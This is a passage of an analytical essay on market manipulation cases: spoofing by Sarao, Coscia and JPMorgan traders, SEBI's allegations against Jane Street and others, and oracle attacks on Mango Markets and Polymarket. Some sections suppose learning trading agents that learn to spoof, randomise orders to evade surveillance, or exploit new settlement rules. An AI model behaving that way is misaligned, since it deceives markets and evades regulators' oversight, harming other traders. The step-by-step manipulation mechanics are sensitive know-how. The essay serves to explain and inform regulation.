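US authorities made a weaker claim. The CFTC alleged that his orders contributed to an imbalance in the E-mini order book, and that this imbalance contributed to the conditions behind the crash. LaBerta likewise described the imbalance as one cause among others, and noted that buy and sell orders had begun to diverge early that morning.

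The timing also makes it unlikely that Sarao's orders alone caused the crash. He switched off his main program at 1:40, about two minutes before the steepest part of the fall, although he kept placing smaller false orders until about 1:45. He had run the same program for 254 minutes the day before, compared with about 265 on the day of the crash, and the market had not collapsed. But his orders on May 6 were unusually large. Just before he cancelled them, they nearly equaled all the buy orders in the book combined, so they probably did make the market more fragile.

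The crash doesn't seem to have made him unusually rich. He earned about $879,000 from E-minis that day and $877,000 two days earlier.

Traders did not stop the fall by themselves, and by 1:45 few buyers remained. CME then paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Prices stabilised after the pause, and most shares had recovered by 2:00.

### JPMorgan's metals and Treasury desks

In the largest spoofing case, traders at JPMorgan placed hundreds of thousands of false orders for precious metals and US government bond futures between 2008 and 2016, according to the CFTC (2020). They included the heads of the precious metals and government bond trading desks. Schoenberg and Robinson (2020), in *JP Morgan will pay record settlement to resolve ‘spoofing’ case*, report that 15 traders were involved and that other market participants lost more than $300 million.

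JPMorgan admitted wrongdoing and agreed to pay $920.2 million, made up of a $436.4 million penalty, $172.0 million in profits and $311.7 million in compensation. On these figures, the victims lost almost twice as much as the bank gained.

The practice continued at JPMorgan for years after several warnings. The bank's surveillance system raised alerts, a trader alleged misconduct internally, and both CME and the CFTC made inquiries. But the bank's securities subsidiary failed to investigate properly, and the CFTC found that some of JPMorgan's early replies had misled its investigators.

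The cases against individual traders took even longer. The Department of Justice obtained its first guilty plea in October 2018, from the metals trader John Edmonds. In August 2022 a jury convicted Michael Nowak, who had run the metals desk, and the gold trader Gregg Smith. Smith later received a two-year prison sentence. The CFTC's separate lawsuit against the two men ended on December 22, 2025, more than 17 years after the scheme began. FX News Group's *CFTC lawsuit against former JPMorgan traders comes to an end* reports that Smith agreed to a $200,000 penalty that day.

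Smith, Nowak and a third trader, Christopher Jordan, had meanwhile appealed against their convictions. Bloomberg Law's *Former JPMorgan Traders’ Spoofing Convictions Affirmed on Appeal* (2025) summarises their main argument, which was that spoofing may distort supply and demand but doesn't misrepresent the futures contract itself, so the people who traded with them got "exactly what they paid for". They compared a spoofer to a negotiator who bluffs about how badly they want a deal.

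The appeal court rejected this in August 2025. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the judges relied on *Kousisis v. United States*, a Supreme Court decision from earlier that year that lets prosecutors prove wire fraud without proving that the victim lost money. US prosecutors can therefore treat a deceptive order as fraud as well as spoofing, even if the counterparty bought a sound contract at the displayed price.

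### Seconds to correct, years to punish

Traders corrected each distortion quickly, but the sanctions came years later. Coscia's cycles lasted less than a second, and Sarao's automated programs typically ran for three to seven minutes at a time.

| Case | Spoofing took place | From first conduct to sanction | Gain | Total payment | Break-even chance of a sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coscia | August to October 2011 | 2 years | $1.7 million | $4.5 million | 37% |
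| Sarao | April 2010 to April 2015, with gaps | 6½ years | $12.9 million | $38.6 million | 33% |
| JPMorgan | 2008 to 2016 | 12 years | $172 million | $920 million | 19% |

The last column estimates how likely a sanction must be to make spoofing unprofitable on average. A spoofer who gains G and pays F in total if caught has an expected profit of G − pF, where p is the chance of being caught. This is positive when p is below G/F. Coscia's figures combine the British and American cases. CME and the CFTC both ordered him to give up the same profits, so his total payment counts them once.

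The calculation leaves out prison, trading bans and lawyers' fees, which make spoofing less attractive. It also leaves out the delay before the penalty, which makes spoofing more attractive because the spoofer can use the money in the meantime. Nobody knows the chance of being caught, but a trader who thought it was one in ten would have expected to profit in all three cases.

Coscia's program ran tens of thousands of cycles in ten weeks, and the first fine came 21 months after it stopped. Coscia may have worried about a fine, but a learning agent trained only on its trading profits would have no incentive to avoid one. It could learn from every cycle long before its owner had a penalty to subtract from its reward.

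### Can an agent intend to cancel?

The US spoofing ban applies to orders that a trader places with "the intent to cancel" them before they are filled. Prosecutors don't have to show that the trader meant to manipulate the price. CFTC guidance requires only some degree of intent to cancel, according to the law firm Reed Smith (2013).

The law needs a test like this because traders routinely cancel orders. Coscia's lawyers pointed out that high-frequency traders cancel 98% of theirs. Judge Ripple answered that an honest trader cancels when something changes, whereas Coscia never wanted his large orders to be filled. His program cancelled them if the small order was filled, if too much time passed, or if anyone began to trade with them.

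This test could be hard to apply to an agent that learned to spoof by maximising profit, as some agents have in simulations. Coscia asked his programmer for a decoy, and Sarao wrote about spoofing in emails. A learning agent's developer might never have thought about false orders, and the agent itself would leave no emails as evidence. Azzutti, Ringe and Stiehl (2021), in *Machine Learning, Market Manipulation, and Collusion on Capital Markets*, argue that opaque trading algorithms can undermine market abuse laws that depend on traditional tests such as intent and causation. The AFM, the Dutch markets regulator, agrees that it is complicated to establish intent afterwards when a firm can't explain why its model placed an order.

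A learned spoofing strategy would probably still leave statistical evidence like some of that used against Coscia. In Chicago, other traders filled 36% of his small orders but only 0.08% of his large ones. Fewer than 1% of his large orders stayed in the market for more than a second, compared with 65% of those from other high-frequency traders.

Investigators could also experiment on the agent, which they can't do with a person. They could put a copy in a simulated market, let one of its large orders come close to being filled, and see whether it cancels. They could then test it among simulated traders who ignore the order book. If the agent stopped placing large orders, this would suggest that it had been placing them to make other traders react. Neither test would prove that anyone at the firm knew about the spoofing beforehand, but a firm that kept the agent running after seeing the results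 could hardly claim not to know.

Other rules don't require the firm to have intended to deceive. US law also bans reckless deceptive trading schemes, and the court found that Sarao had violated this ban, among others. JPMorgan's subsidiary was liable for poor supervision as well as for its traders' orders. A firm that ignored repeated alerts about a learning agent would be in a similar position.

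The British rule that the FCA applied to Coscia is based on effects, covering orders that give, or are likely to give, "a false or misleading impression" of supply, demand or price. The FCA found a breach even though it saw no significant impact on the prices of the products he traded. But it also concluded that he had acted deliberately, so his case didn't test how the rule applies to accidental spoofing. The law also protected anyone who had taken all reasonable precautions, so a case about a learning agent might depend on how carefully the firm had tested and monitored it.

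A drawback of an effects rule is that honest orders can mislead people too. A fund that offers 50,000 shares and withdraws the offer when good news arrives has briefly made supply look larger than it turned out to be. If regulators punished every such order, large investors would show less of what they wanted to trade, and the book would become less informative. The intent test protects these investors. For a learning agent, asking whether it would have let the order trade if nothing had changed could protect honest orders in much the same way.

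European rules on algorithmic trading put more of the burden on firms. The AFM notes that they already require firms to be able to reconstruct trading decisions afterwards, and forbid trading algorithms from behaving in unintended ways. A firm that says it never intended its agent to spoof therefore comes close to admitting a violation. The AFM also wants firms to record each version of a model, its retraining and any changes to its objective, and to show that safeguards still work after retraining. It suggests that a named person or company should be responsible for each agent if agents begin to create others.

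The argument that a learning agent could escape the law is therefore fairly strong for criminal charges against individuals but much weaker for civil penalties against firms. Regulators would still have to notice the spoofing, and the AFM warns that algorithms could make patterns harder to detect by randomising their timing or spreading their orders across exchanges. Sarao asked for varied order sizes to avoid recognition, and an agent that lost reward whenever surveillance flagged its orders might learn to vary their sizes too.

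## Settlement prices: the Indian index cases of 2023 to 2026

Unlike a spoofer, a trader who wants to move a settlement price doesn't need to fool anyone, because the formula counts every real trade.

In July 2025 India's securities regulator, SEBI, accused the American trading firm Jane Street of moving a share index to profit from options on it. In August 2026 India introduced a new way of setting closing prices, and 16 days later SEBI alleged that two other firms had manipulated the new process. SEBI has issued only interim orders in these cases, so its allegations are not final findings.

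### How a small market sets the payout of a large one

The Bank Nifty index tracks 12 Indian bank stocks. A call option on it pays the amount by which the index finishes above a chosen level, called the strike, and a put option pays the amount by which it finishes below. If the index settles at 46,064, a put with a strike of 47,000 pays ₹936 and a call with the same strike pays nothing.

In the period SEBI examined, an index's closing level came from each stock's volume-weighted average price (VWAP) between 3:00 and 3:30 p.m., which weights each price by the number of shares traded at it. If 100 shares trade at ₹500 and 300 at ₹504, the VWAP is ₹503.

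On the day options expire, far more money depends on this average than is traded in the stocks that set it. On January 17, 2024, trading in the 12 stocks totaled ₹29,225 crore. (A crore is ten million, and ₹100 crore was then worth about $12 million.) Trading in Bank Nifty options was 353 times as large in cash-equivalent terms, which count each option as the value of shares that would gain or lose the same amount when the index moves slightly. About 1.6 million people and firms traded the options, while only 4,675 traded all three of the largest stocks in the index.

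As in Kumar and Seppi's model of futures, a firm with a large enough options position can lose money pushing the price and still profit overall. If a firm sells ₹3,000 crore of bank stocks at prices 0.1% worse on average, the selling costs it ₹3 crore. If it also holds options equivalent to a ₹40,000 crore bet against the index, a settlement level 0.1% lower raises their value by about ₹40 crore.

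### SEBI's allegations against Jane Street

SEBI's inquiry began with press reports in April 2024 about a US lawsuit in which Jane Street alleged that others were using its secret strategies for trading Indian options. On July 3, 2025, without first hearing the firm, SEBI barred four Jane Street companies from the market and impounded ₹4,843.57 crore, about $570 million. *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (2025), a circular from India's National Stock Exchange (NSE), reproduces the order.

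Between January 2023 and March 2025, Jane Street made ₹43,289 crore on Indian index options and lost ₹7,687 crore on stocks, stock futures and index futures. SEBI stressed that profits alone are no sign of illegality, but it used them to choose which days to examine, starting from Jane Street's 30 most profitable days in Bank Nifty options. It ended up with 18 days, on which it alleged two patterns of manipulation.

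SEBI called the first pattern "intraday index manipulation" and alleged that it occurred on 15 days. Its sample day was January 17, 2024, when Bank Nifty opened 3% down. News reports attributed the fall to disappointing results from HDFC Bank.

| January 17, 2024 | Bank stocks and futures | Bank Nifty options |
|---|---|---|
| 9:15 to 11:47 a.m. | Bought ₹4,370 crore | Added ₹32,115 crore of bets on a fall |
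| 11:49 a.m. to 3:30 p.m. | Sold ₹5,372 crore | Closed some bets at a profit, let others expire |
| Result for the day | Lost ₹61.6 crore | Made ₹734.9 crore |

SEBI alleges that the morning purchases pushed up the index, which let Jane Street sell calls at inflated prices and buy puts cheaply. The afternoon sales then allegedly pushed the index down while the firm held a much larger bet on a fall. Jane Street made about ₹12 on options for every rupee it lost on stocks and futures. Over all 15 days, it made ₹3,914 crore on options and lost ₹199.7 crore on stocks and futures.

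SEBI called the second pattern "extended marking the close" and alleged it on three days. On July 10, 2024, Jane Street traded little in the bank stocks until 2:30 p.m. In the last hour it sold ₹2,800 crore of bank stocks, stock futures and index futures, and accounted for more than 35% of all trading in the stock futures. Its options bet against the index grew from ₹27,225 crore to ₹44,154 crore over the same hour. At that size, each 0.1% fall in the settlement level was worth roughly ₹44 crore. Jane Street made ₹560 crore on Bank Nifty options over the three days.

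In February 2025 the exchange, on SEBI's instructions, wrote to Jane Street, telling it to avoid large positions and stop this kind of trading. SEBI alleges the firm carried on. On May 15, 2025, it held large bets on a rise in the Nifty, a broader index, and bought ₹4,911 crore of stock futures and ₹2,505 crore of index futures in the last two hours of trading. SEBI alleges the same pattern on two other days that month. The Bank Nifty profits are roughly ₹370 crore less than the impounded sum, and these three days presumably account for the difference.

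### The arbitrage defence

Jane Street denied manipulation before the Securities Appellate Tribunal, which hears appeals against SEBI, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court* (2026). It says it was engaged in arbitrage, which means buying something where it is cheap and selling it where it is expensive. In August 2024 it had told SEBI that the trades were meant to "remove unwanted delta", or offset exposure to the index.

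Prices in SEBI's own order give the arbitrage defence some support. Buying a call and selling a put with the same strike has the same payoff as buying the index at that strike. The index level at which options traders are dealing is therefore the strike plus the price of the call minus the price of the put. At the end of the first minute on January 17, the call with a strike of 47,000 cost ₹479.90 and the put ₹144.90, which implies a level of 47,335. The index calculated from stock prices was only 46,814.

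| End of minute | Index from stock prices | Level implied by options | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:15 | 46,814 | 47,335 | 521 |
| 9:16 | 46,879 | 47,180 | 300 |
| 9:17 | 47,015 | 47,109 | 95 |
| 9:20 | 47,144 | 47,237 | 93 |
| 9:22 | 47,177 | 47,187 | 10 |

An arbitrageur who saw this gap would buy the stocks and sell the index through options, as Jane Street did, and the buying would help close the gap. The table also counts against SEBI's claim that the rising index misled options traders, because the level implied by options was already higher than the index and fell as the index rose during these eight minutes. This evidence is limited because some of the first minute's prices may have been out of date and Jane Street was already trading by then.

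The size of the options position is much harder to explain. An arbitrageur buys roughly as much as it sells, but in those eight minutes Jane Street bought ₹572 crore of the six biggest stocks and their futures and took on ₹8,751 crore of options exposure in the other direction. Most of that exposure was a bet that the index would fall. The bet was legal in itself, but it gave Jane Street a strong reason to want a low close. The firm also kept buying until 11:47, long after the gap had nearly closed, though it may have reopened.

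Arbitrage could explain some of the late selling. A firm that owns the stocks and has sold the index through options can sell the stocks gradually between 3:00 and 3:30 to receive about the average price that settles the options. But on January 17, Jane Street began selling at 11:49, more than three hours before the averaging period.

SEBI argued that the stock trades made no economic sense by themselves because they lost money. The losses are weak evidence, since a hedge often loses money when the position it protects gains.

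SEBI's measure of price impact is also weak. It adds up the difference each time Jane Street bought above the last traded price. If buyers pay ₹100.05 and sellers accept ₹100.00, someone who buys 1,000 times, each time just after a sale, is counted as pushing the price up by ₹50 even though it hasn't changed. By this measure, Jane Street pushed Bank Nifty up by 49,048 points in the morning and everyone else pushed it down by 49,194, when the index stood at about 47,000. The measure shows that Jane Street bought aggressively, but not how far it moved the index. Jane Street's share of trading, between 15% and 25% in nearly all the stocks, is better evidence that it could have moved prices.

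The July 10 allegation has a different weakness. SEBI described a sharp fall in the index in the last 45 to 60 minutes, but its own figures show that Bank Nifty futures rose slightly while Jane Street was selling them, from 52,283 to 52,312. They might have risen further without the selling, but SEBI would have to show that. Only ₹163 crore of the sales were in the bank stocks, whose prices determine the settlement level. The rest were in futures, which would affect the settlement level only if other traders then sold the stocks.

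SEBI's choice of days also makes the pattern look more reliable than it may have been. If a firm bets heavily on an index, the index will have moved in its favor on its 30 most profitable days. To show that the alleged tactic worked, SEBI would need to include days when Jane Street traded the same way and lost.

### Where the appeal stands

Jane Street also argues that officials had already looked into its trading and found nothing wrong. It cited the exchange's surveillance reports to the tribunal in September 2026, according to *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation* (Kochuveedan, 2026). If the reports do support this argument, they matter, because the exchange has detailed records of the trading. But the exchange wrote in a letter of February 2025 that the trading appeared "fraudulent and manipulative". SEBI had ordered the letter, so it isn't clear that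 this was the exchange's own opinion.

The tribunal has not yet ruled on the trades themselves. The October 2026 hearings were about documents. According to Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* (2026), Jane Street wanted order logs showing counterparties, times, prices and quantities. SEBI replied that it had already handed over everything it relied on, and that the counterparties were irrelevant because it didn't allege collusion with them. VCCircle's *Jane Street trying to delay probe, seeking ‘absurd’ amount of data* (2026) reports that SEBI also called the amount of data "absurd" and accused the firm of trying to delay the investigation. On October 21 the tribunal reserved its order for a later date.

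Part of SEBI's case is that Jane Street enticed small investors into trading at bad prices. That claim would be weaker if most of the options buyers turned out to be professional firms, although moving the settlement price would still have harmed whoever was on the other side.

Jane Street has placed the impounded sum in an escrow account, and SEBI has lifted the trading ban. The firm can't use the money while the case continues, so it has lost the alleged profit, at least for now.

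### A new closing auction

On August 3, 2026, India stopped using the half-hour average to set closing prices for stocks that have derivatives. Under the new method, normal trading ended at 3:15 p.m. The exchange calculated a reference price over the next five minutes, then collected orders from 3:20 to 3:30 and set a single closing price that balanced buy and sell orders.

SEBI's chairman, Tuhin Kanta Pandey, said that the old system had been open to manipulation through late trades and that Australia, Europe, the US and Japan used similar auctions. An auction can make a price harder to move by bringing many buyers and sellers together at once, but if few take part, one large order can move the price a long way. Options also kept trading during India's auction, so a jump in the expected closing price could affect them before the auction ended.

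On August 12, Pandey said that SEBI had seen no manipulation in the new system, according to The Pioneer's *No manipulation observed in closing auction sessions* (2026). The trading that SEBI later called manipulative took place the next day, when weekly options on another index, the Sensex, expired.

Prokerala's *SEBI flags alleged manipulation in first Closing Auction Session order* (2026) gives SEBI's account. From a reference level of 77,830, the Sensex jumped 362 points in about two seconds, 133 points in about 12 seconds and 405 points in 28 seconds during the auction, and it closed at 78,080. In an interim order on August 19, SEBI alleged that two firms, Copthall Mauritius Investment (a JPMorgan entity) and Mansi Share and Stock Broking, had used aggressive stock orders to move the index and benefit their derivatives positions. SEBI barred both from trading and attributed the upward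 pressure to Copthall.

The three jumps add up to about 900 points, but the index closed only 250 points above its reference level. Sell orders must have undone most of the rise within the ten-minute auction. The index was still 0.3% higher when the options settled.

A large but honest order might also move the index by hundreds of points in seconds in a new auction that few traders had learned to use, so these figures don't establish manipulation. SEBI would need to show that the firms placed their orders in a way that made sense only because of their options. Thin participation would be consistent with Pandey's remark, the day before the disputed auction, that the problem so far was with understanding the system.

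On the day of the order, he argued that the auction made manipulation easier to detect than the old average had (Free Press Journal, *SEBI Chief Warns Of Strict Action Against Closing Auction Session Manipulation*, 2026). SEBI acted within six days, which supports his point about detection, but the auction may also make manipulation easier to carry out.

### Back to the half-hour average

On September 12, SEBI proposed to change how options settle on expiry day, citing "hyperactivity" in expiring index options. The Pioneer's *SEBI proposes changes to expiry-day settlement price methodology* (2026) describes two possible methods. The first would use only trades from the last 30 minutes of normal trading. The second would combine these trades with those in the auction, weighting each period by the value traded in it.

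Under the combined formula, if ₹9,000 crore changed hands in the half hour and ₹1,000 crore in the auction, the auction would have a weight of 10%, and moving the auction price by 1% would move the settlement price by 0.1%. But a manipulator could raise that weight by trading more in the auction. Another ₹1,000 crore would raise it to 18%.

SEBI chose the half-hour average and announced the final rules on October 15, to take effect on December 7, 2026. Prokerala's *SEBI revises closing auction timings, retains 30-minute VWAP for expiry-day settlement* (2026) says SEBI kept this method, while *SEBI to partly reverse derivative settlement rules after pushback* (2026), a Reuters report in VCCircle, calls the change a partial reversal. Reuters' description fits the August case better, since SEBI alleged that the two firms had moved the auction price to benefit their options. SEBI has said it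 could adopt the combined formula after at least a year.

The auction will still set closing prices for stocks, but it will run from 3:30 to 3:40, after expiring index options have stopped trading. Pushing prices in the auction will therefore no longer change what those options pay. After 3:36, traders won't be able to cancel or change market orders, which are orders to trade at whatever price is available. The auction will end at a random moment between 3:38 and 3:40, so nobody can time an order for the final second.

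These changes deal with the tactic SEBI alleged in August 2026, but they bring back the average it accused Jane Street of manipulating in July 2024. A half-hour average is harder to move than a price set in one auction, because a manipulator must trade for longer. Polymarket likewise reduced late trading on its Bitcoin contract by replacing a single reading with an average. But a firm with a ₹44,000 crore options position can afford to push the price for half an hour, so the average protects much less against such a firm than against brief pushes.

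### Less liquid stocks

On September 16, 2026, SEBI alleged a related tactic that did not depend on a settlement price. It did so in an interim order against the broker Prrsaar Sampada and a related company, Chaubara Eats, again without hearing them first. According to The New Indian Express' *SEBI cracks down on two 'desi' Jane Street for F&O manipulation* (2026), the case covers trading between December 2025 and June 2026 in options and futures on smaller, less liquid stocks. SEBI examined 23 instances, 13 involving Prrsaar and 10 involving Chaubara, and froze ₹28.12 crore of alleged gains.

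SEBI alleges that the companies first placed large options orders away from the current price, so that the orders wouldn't trade immediately. SEBI says the companies then alternately bought and sold futures on the same stock to move its price, which triggered the waiting orders.

To see how this could be profitable, suppose an option is worth ₹10 when the future is at ₹500, and gains or loses half as much as the future does. The trader leaves an order to buy the option at ₹9 and another to sell it at ₹11. The trader then sells futures until their price drops to ₹498, which makes the option look worth ₹9, and someone sells it to the trader. Next, the trader buys futures until their price reaches ₹502, which makes the option look worth ₹11, and someone buys it back. The trader earns ₹2 per option, and makes a net profit if the options position is large enough for these gains to exceed the losses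 on the futures.

This scheme, unlike a settlement scheme, exploits the other participants, who sensibly use the futures price to value the option. The trader profits because they adjust so quickly. In a less liquid stock, moving the futures price costs less, and there are fewer traders to push it back.

The exchange questioned Prrsaar in February and March 2026, and Prrsaar stopped trading this way in its own account. SEBI and the exchange later found what SEBI called a similar pattern at Chaubara. If the allegation is correct, the questioning moved the activity to another account instead of ending it. Prokerala's *SEBI cracks down on alleged futures-options manipulation, freezes Rs 28.12 crore* (2026) reports that the companies and four individuals may trade shares again once they deposit the money, but may not trade equity derivatives while the investigation continues.

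### How quickly traders test a new rule

The three cases moved at very different speeds.

| Case | Alleged conduct | First warning or order | Time from conduct to interim order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jane Street | January 17, 2024 (sample day) | Letter in February 2025 | 17½ months |
| Prrsaar and Chaubara | From December 2025 | Exchange's questions in February 2026 | About 9 months |
| Closing auction | August 13, 2026 | Interim order on August 19 | 6 days |

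The auction had been running for ten days when the alleged manipulation took place. If SEBI is right, traders exploited the new rule almost at once, which is plausible because the formula was public and large firms could work out in advance how their orders would affect it. The auction's violent price moves within its first two weeks revealed a weakness even if SEBI is wrong.

Changing the rule took longer. The new settlement method takes effect 116 days after the disputed auction, and about 16 more weekly Sensex expiries fall in between. A trader who found a weakness on August 13 could have used it again at each of them, unless deterred by surveillance or the threat of a ban. A rule change also doesn't recover past profits. SEBI could do that only through its orders against individual firms, which the firms can contest for years.

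A trading agent could test a new rule even sooner than people can, because its developer could put the published formula into a simulator and train the agent before the rule took effect. The simulated traders might respond differently from real ones, but the formula would be the same.

If the agent's reward were total profit, it would also learn to accept losses in the stock market, because its options profits would exceed them. Using separate agents for stocks and options, each rewarded only for its own profits, would remove the stock-trading agent's incentive to accept losses, as long as the two couldn't cooperate. Separate rewards would also make honest hedging harder, since a hedge has to lose money when the position it protects gains. Hedging also makes manipulation harder to detect. Large options profits alongside futures losses on the same stocks triggered the alerts about Prrsaar,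 but an honest hedger can produce the same pattern.

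## Prediction-market rulings and blockchain price feeds

In the Indian cases, the settlement price came from shares that anyone could trade, so other traders had a chance to trade against a manipulator. A prediction market often pays according to something nobody can trade, such as a vote, a map or a thermometer reading. Blockchain lending platforms use market prices, but these can come from markets far smaller than the sums that depend on them. In both settings, a trader can collect a payout without persuading traders in the main market of anything.

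### How a contract or a loan gets its number

To resolve a prediction-market contract, someone has to declare which outcome happened. Polymarket leaves this job to UMA, an oracle service that runs on a blockchain. Someone proposes an answer, and it becomes final unless another person disputes it during a challenge period, as UMA's *Improving Oracle Efficiency with Managed Proposers* (2025) explains. If a dispute persists, holders of UMA's cryptocurrency vote on the answer.

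Accepting a proposed answer unless someone objects is quick and cheap because most questions have obvious answers, but it relies on people checking the proposals. In March 2025, anyone could propose an answer by putting up a $750 bond. Suppose a trader holds contracts that will pay $100,000 if a false answer stands, and loses only the bond if it doesn't. The trader profits on average from proposing the false answer if the chance that nobody objects is more than about 0.7%.

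A lending platform needs a price rather than a ruling. Borrowers are often anonymous, so the platform asks for collateral and lends only part of its value. A smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds and pays out money automatically, reads the collateral's price from an oracle. If the oracle reports a price of $2 per token and the platform lends half the collateral's value, a borrower can post 1,000 tokens and borrow $1,000. If the tokens are really worth 20 cents each, the borrower can abandon $200 of collateral and keep the $1,000.

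### Mango Markets

On October 11, 2022, Avraham Eisenberg took about $110 million this way from Mango Markets, a platform for lending, borrowing and trading cryptocurrencies. He put about $5 million into each of two accounts. One account then sold the other about 480 million perpetual futures on Mango's own token, MNGO. Perpetual futures are contracts that track a price and never expire. At about 4 cents each, these contracts covered about $18 million of the token.

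The two accounts together had no exposure to the price, since one would gain whatever the other lost. But the losing account could lose only the $5 million in it, and the platform would bear any further loss.

Mango's oracle took its price from three exchanges where few people traded MNGO, and Eisenberg bought heavily on all three. According to the CFTC, which sued him in January 2023, the price rose more than thirteenfold within half an hour. Each one-cent rise added about $4.8 million to the buying account on paper, so at 50 cents its gain would have been about $220 million. Mango's program accepted the gain as collateral. Eisenberg borrowed other cryptocurrencies against it and withdrew them, without needing a buyer who thought MNGO was worth 50 cents.

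Within hours, traders had brought the price back down to around its starting level, but by then the collateral was nearly worthless and the borrowed money was gone.

The loss fell first on Mango's depositors, most of whom had taken no position on MNGO's price. Eisenberg then negotiated with the platform's token holders, who voted to let him keep about $47 million if he returned about $67 million. Mango used its treasury to help repay depositors, so the token holders ended up bearing much of the loss.

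Averaging the price over time would have made the attack much harder. With a 24-hour average, half an hour at thirteen times the normal price would have raised the oracle's price by only 25%, or about one cent, and the buying account would have gained less than $5 million.

A slow average can be exploited in a different way, though. Suppose a token's real price falls from $1 to 20 cents and stays there for an hour. The 24-hour average is still about 97 cents, so a platform that lends half of the average price will lend 48 cents against a token that costs 20 cents. Anyone can profit by buying the token, borrowing against it and never repaying the loan. The designer has to choose between an oracle that reports false spikes and one that is slow to report real crashes, unless the platform also limits how much people can borrow against thinly traded tokens.

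### Did he break the rules?

Eisenberg identified himself publicly within days. He called the trades "legal open market actions, using the protocol as designed". His lawyers built his defence around the same idea, arguing that the purchases were real and that the program had lent exactly what its formula allowed.

Prosecutors charged him in January 2023, and a jury convicted him in April 2024 of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud, according to TRM Labs' *Federal Judge Overturns All Criminal Convictions in Mango Markets Case*. On May 23, 2025, the trial judge, Arun Subramanian, threw out all three convictions.

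Only part of the ruling supports Eisenberg's defence. The judge vacated the two commodities convictions because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong place, which doesn't settle whether the trading was lawful. Prosecutors had pointed to a vendor with staff in Manhattan who helped identify the manipulation, and to an investor in Poughkeepsie, New York, who couldn't withdraw MNGO. Venable's *Venue Fatal in Crypto Fraud Case* (2025) explains that the judge found neither was an essential part of the alleged crimes.

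The judge also found too little evidence that Eisenberg had made a false statement to Mango, and acquitted him of wire fraud. This is the finding that matters most for automated platforms, because prosecutors can charge a borrower who lies to a bank about the value of collateral, but have much less to work with when a program reads the price itself and asks the borrower nothing. They could still argue that the purchases were manipulation, though only in a court with jurisdiction over the purchases.

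Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader’s Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025) reported that the Justice Department had to decide whether to retry Eisenberg on the two vacated charges. He stayed in prison on an unrelated conviction.

### The Ukraine minerals vote

In early 2025, Polymarket users bet about $7 million on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with President Trump before April. Cryptonewz (2025) reported that the price of "yes" rose from 9% to 100% between March 24 and 25, and that the contract resolved to "yes" without an official agreement. Ukraine and the United States signed a deal on April 30, a month after the deadline.

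The rise from 9% to 100% was driven by news of how token holders were going to vote, though a rise like that would normally suggest that traders had learned something about Ukraine. Once "yes" looked likely to win, even traders who knew there was no deal had a reason to buy it.

Voters are anonymous token holders who have staked their tokens, locking them up in return for the right to vote and earn rewards. According to *Inside UMA Oracle*, by the software company Rock'n'Block, accurate votes earn rewards, while inaccurate or missing votes incur a penalty. UMA has no independent record of the truth to check votes against, so it counts a vote as accurate if the vote matches the result. This works well when everyone expects everyone else to vote honestly. But a voter who thinks "no" is true and expects "yes" to win can avoid the penalty only by voting "yes".

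Voters can also bet on the contracts they judge. Suppose someone has staked $1 million in tokens, and a losing vote costs 0.1% of that, or $1,000. The same person has spent $10,000 on "yes" at 9 cents and will make about $101,000 if "yes" wins. The penalty would have to be about a hundred times larger to offset that profit.

The usual reply is that a dishonest result would make UMA's token less valuable. In this example, a 10% fall in the token's price would cost the voter $100,000, almost wiping out the gain. The strength of this argument depends on how much voters have in tokens compared with bets. Rock'n'Block adds that buying a majority of the tokens would be prohibitively expensive, but an attacker would need only a majority of the tokens that vote, and might need fewer still if other voters prefer to join the winning side.

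Many users blamed a "whale", a holder with enough tokens to sway the result. Nobody has established that this person voted to protect a bet, and voters may just have followed the side they expected to win. Cryptonewz reported that Polymarket acknowledged the contract had resolved too soon but denied that this was a "market failure" requiring refunds. People who had correctly bet on "no" therefore bore the loss.

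### Fewer proposers, the same voters

On May 8, 2025, UMA began displaying Polymarket's clarifications of a contract's terms in its voting software, so that voters would see them before deciding. In August, UMA token holders approved a system that lets Polymarket restrict who can propose answers. The standard whitelist admits addresses that have made at least five proposals in the past six months and have an accuracy rate above 95%.

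The restriction took effect on September 5, more than five months after the minerals ruling. In the first month, incorrect proposals fell by 59% and disputes by 68%, according to UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025). Comparing one month with another can't rule out that the questions had become easier. Polymarket Guide's *Securing the Oracle* reports that the whitelisted addresses had already made 96% of proposals over the previous three months, so the whitelist alone could explain the drop only if the excluded 4% had made most of the mistakes.

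Critics of the change told Polymarket Guide that the problem was checking proposals, not making them. The minerals case partly supports them. A more careful proposer might have waited until April, but a whitelist doesn't stop people with money on the result from voting on a dispute. Under *UMIP-189* (Poettcker, 2025), the proposal for the new system, disputes still go to UMA's token holders.

Some disputes arise because the question is ambiguous. In December 2025, token holders had to vote on a $59 million question about whether Polymarket would launch its US platform by the end of the year. Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025) explains that the company had opened the platform to a small group of testers, and traders disagreed about whether that counted as a launch. An honest voter could have answered either way, which also gives a dishonest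 voter an excuse.

### An edited map

A trader can alter the evidence voters use instead of influencing the voters themselves. In November 2025, Polymarket users bet $1.3 million on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian city of Myrnohrad. The contract relied on a map by the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a research organisation in Washington. Struct reproduces the terms of a similar contract with a later deadline. They required only that some part of a particular intersection be shaded red, and ignored any later loss of control, so a brief edit to the map could permanently decide the payout.

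Someone edited the Institute for the Study of War's (ISW) map to show a Russian advance on the city. According to Responsible Statecraft, the contract resolved, the winners collected their money and the advance disappeared from the map. On November 17, ISW's *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025) confirmed that the edit was unauthorised and apologised. It said someone made the change on the night of November 15 to 16, US Eastern time, and staff removed it before the next day's work began. 404 Media puts the edit earlier, shortly before 10:48 UTC on November 15.

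ISW's statement doesn't mention betting, and nobody has publicly shown that whoever edited the map held a contract. dev.ua reports that ISW removed a staff member's name from its website that day and declined to discuss why. ISW also began posting one notice on the map while edits were in progress and another once they were final. A contract that settled only after the final notice would be safer from an overnight edit, but it would still depend on everyone with access to the final version.

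### A heated sensor

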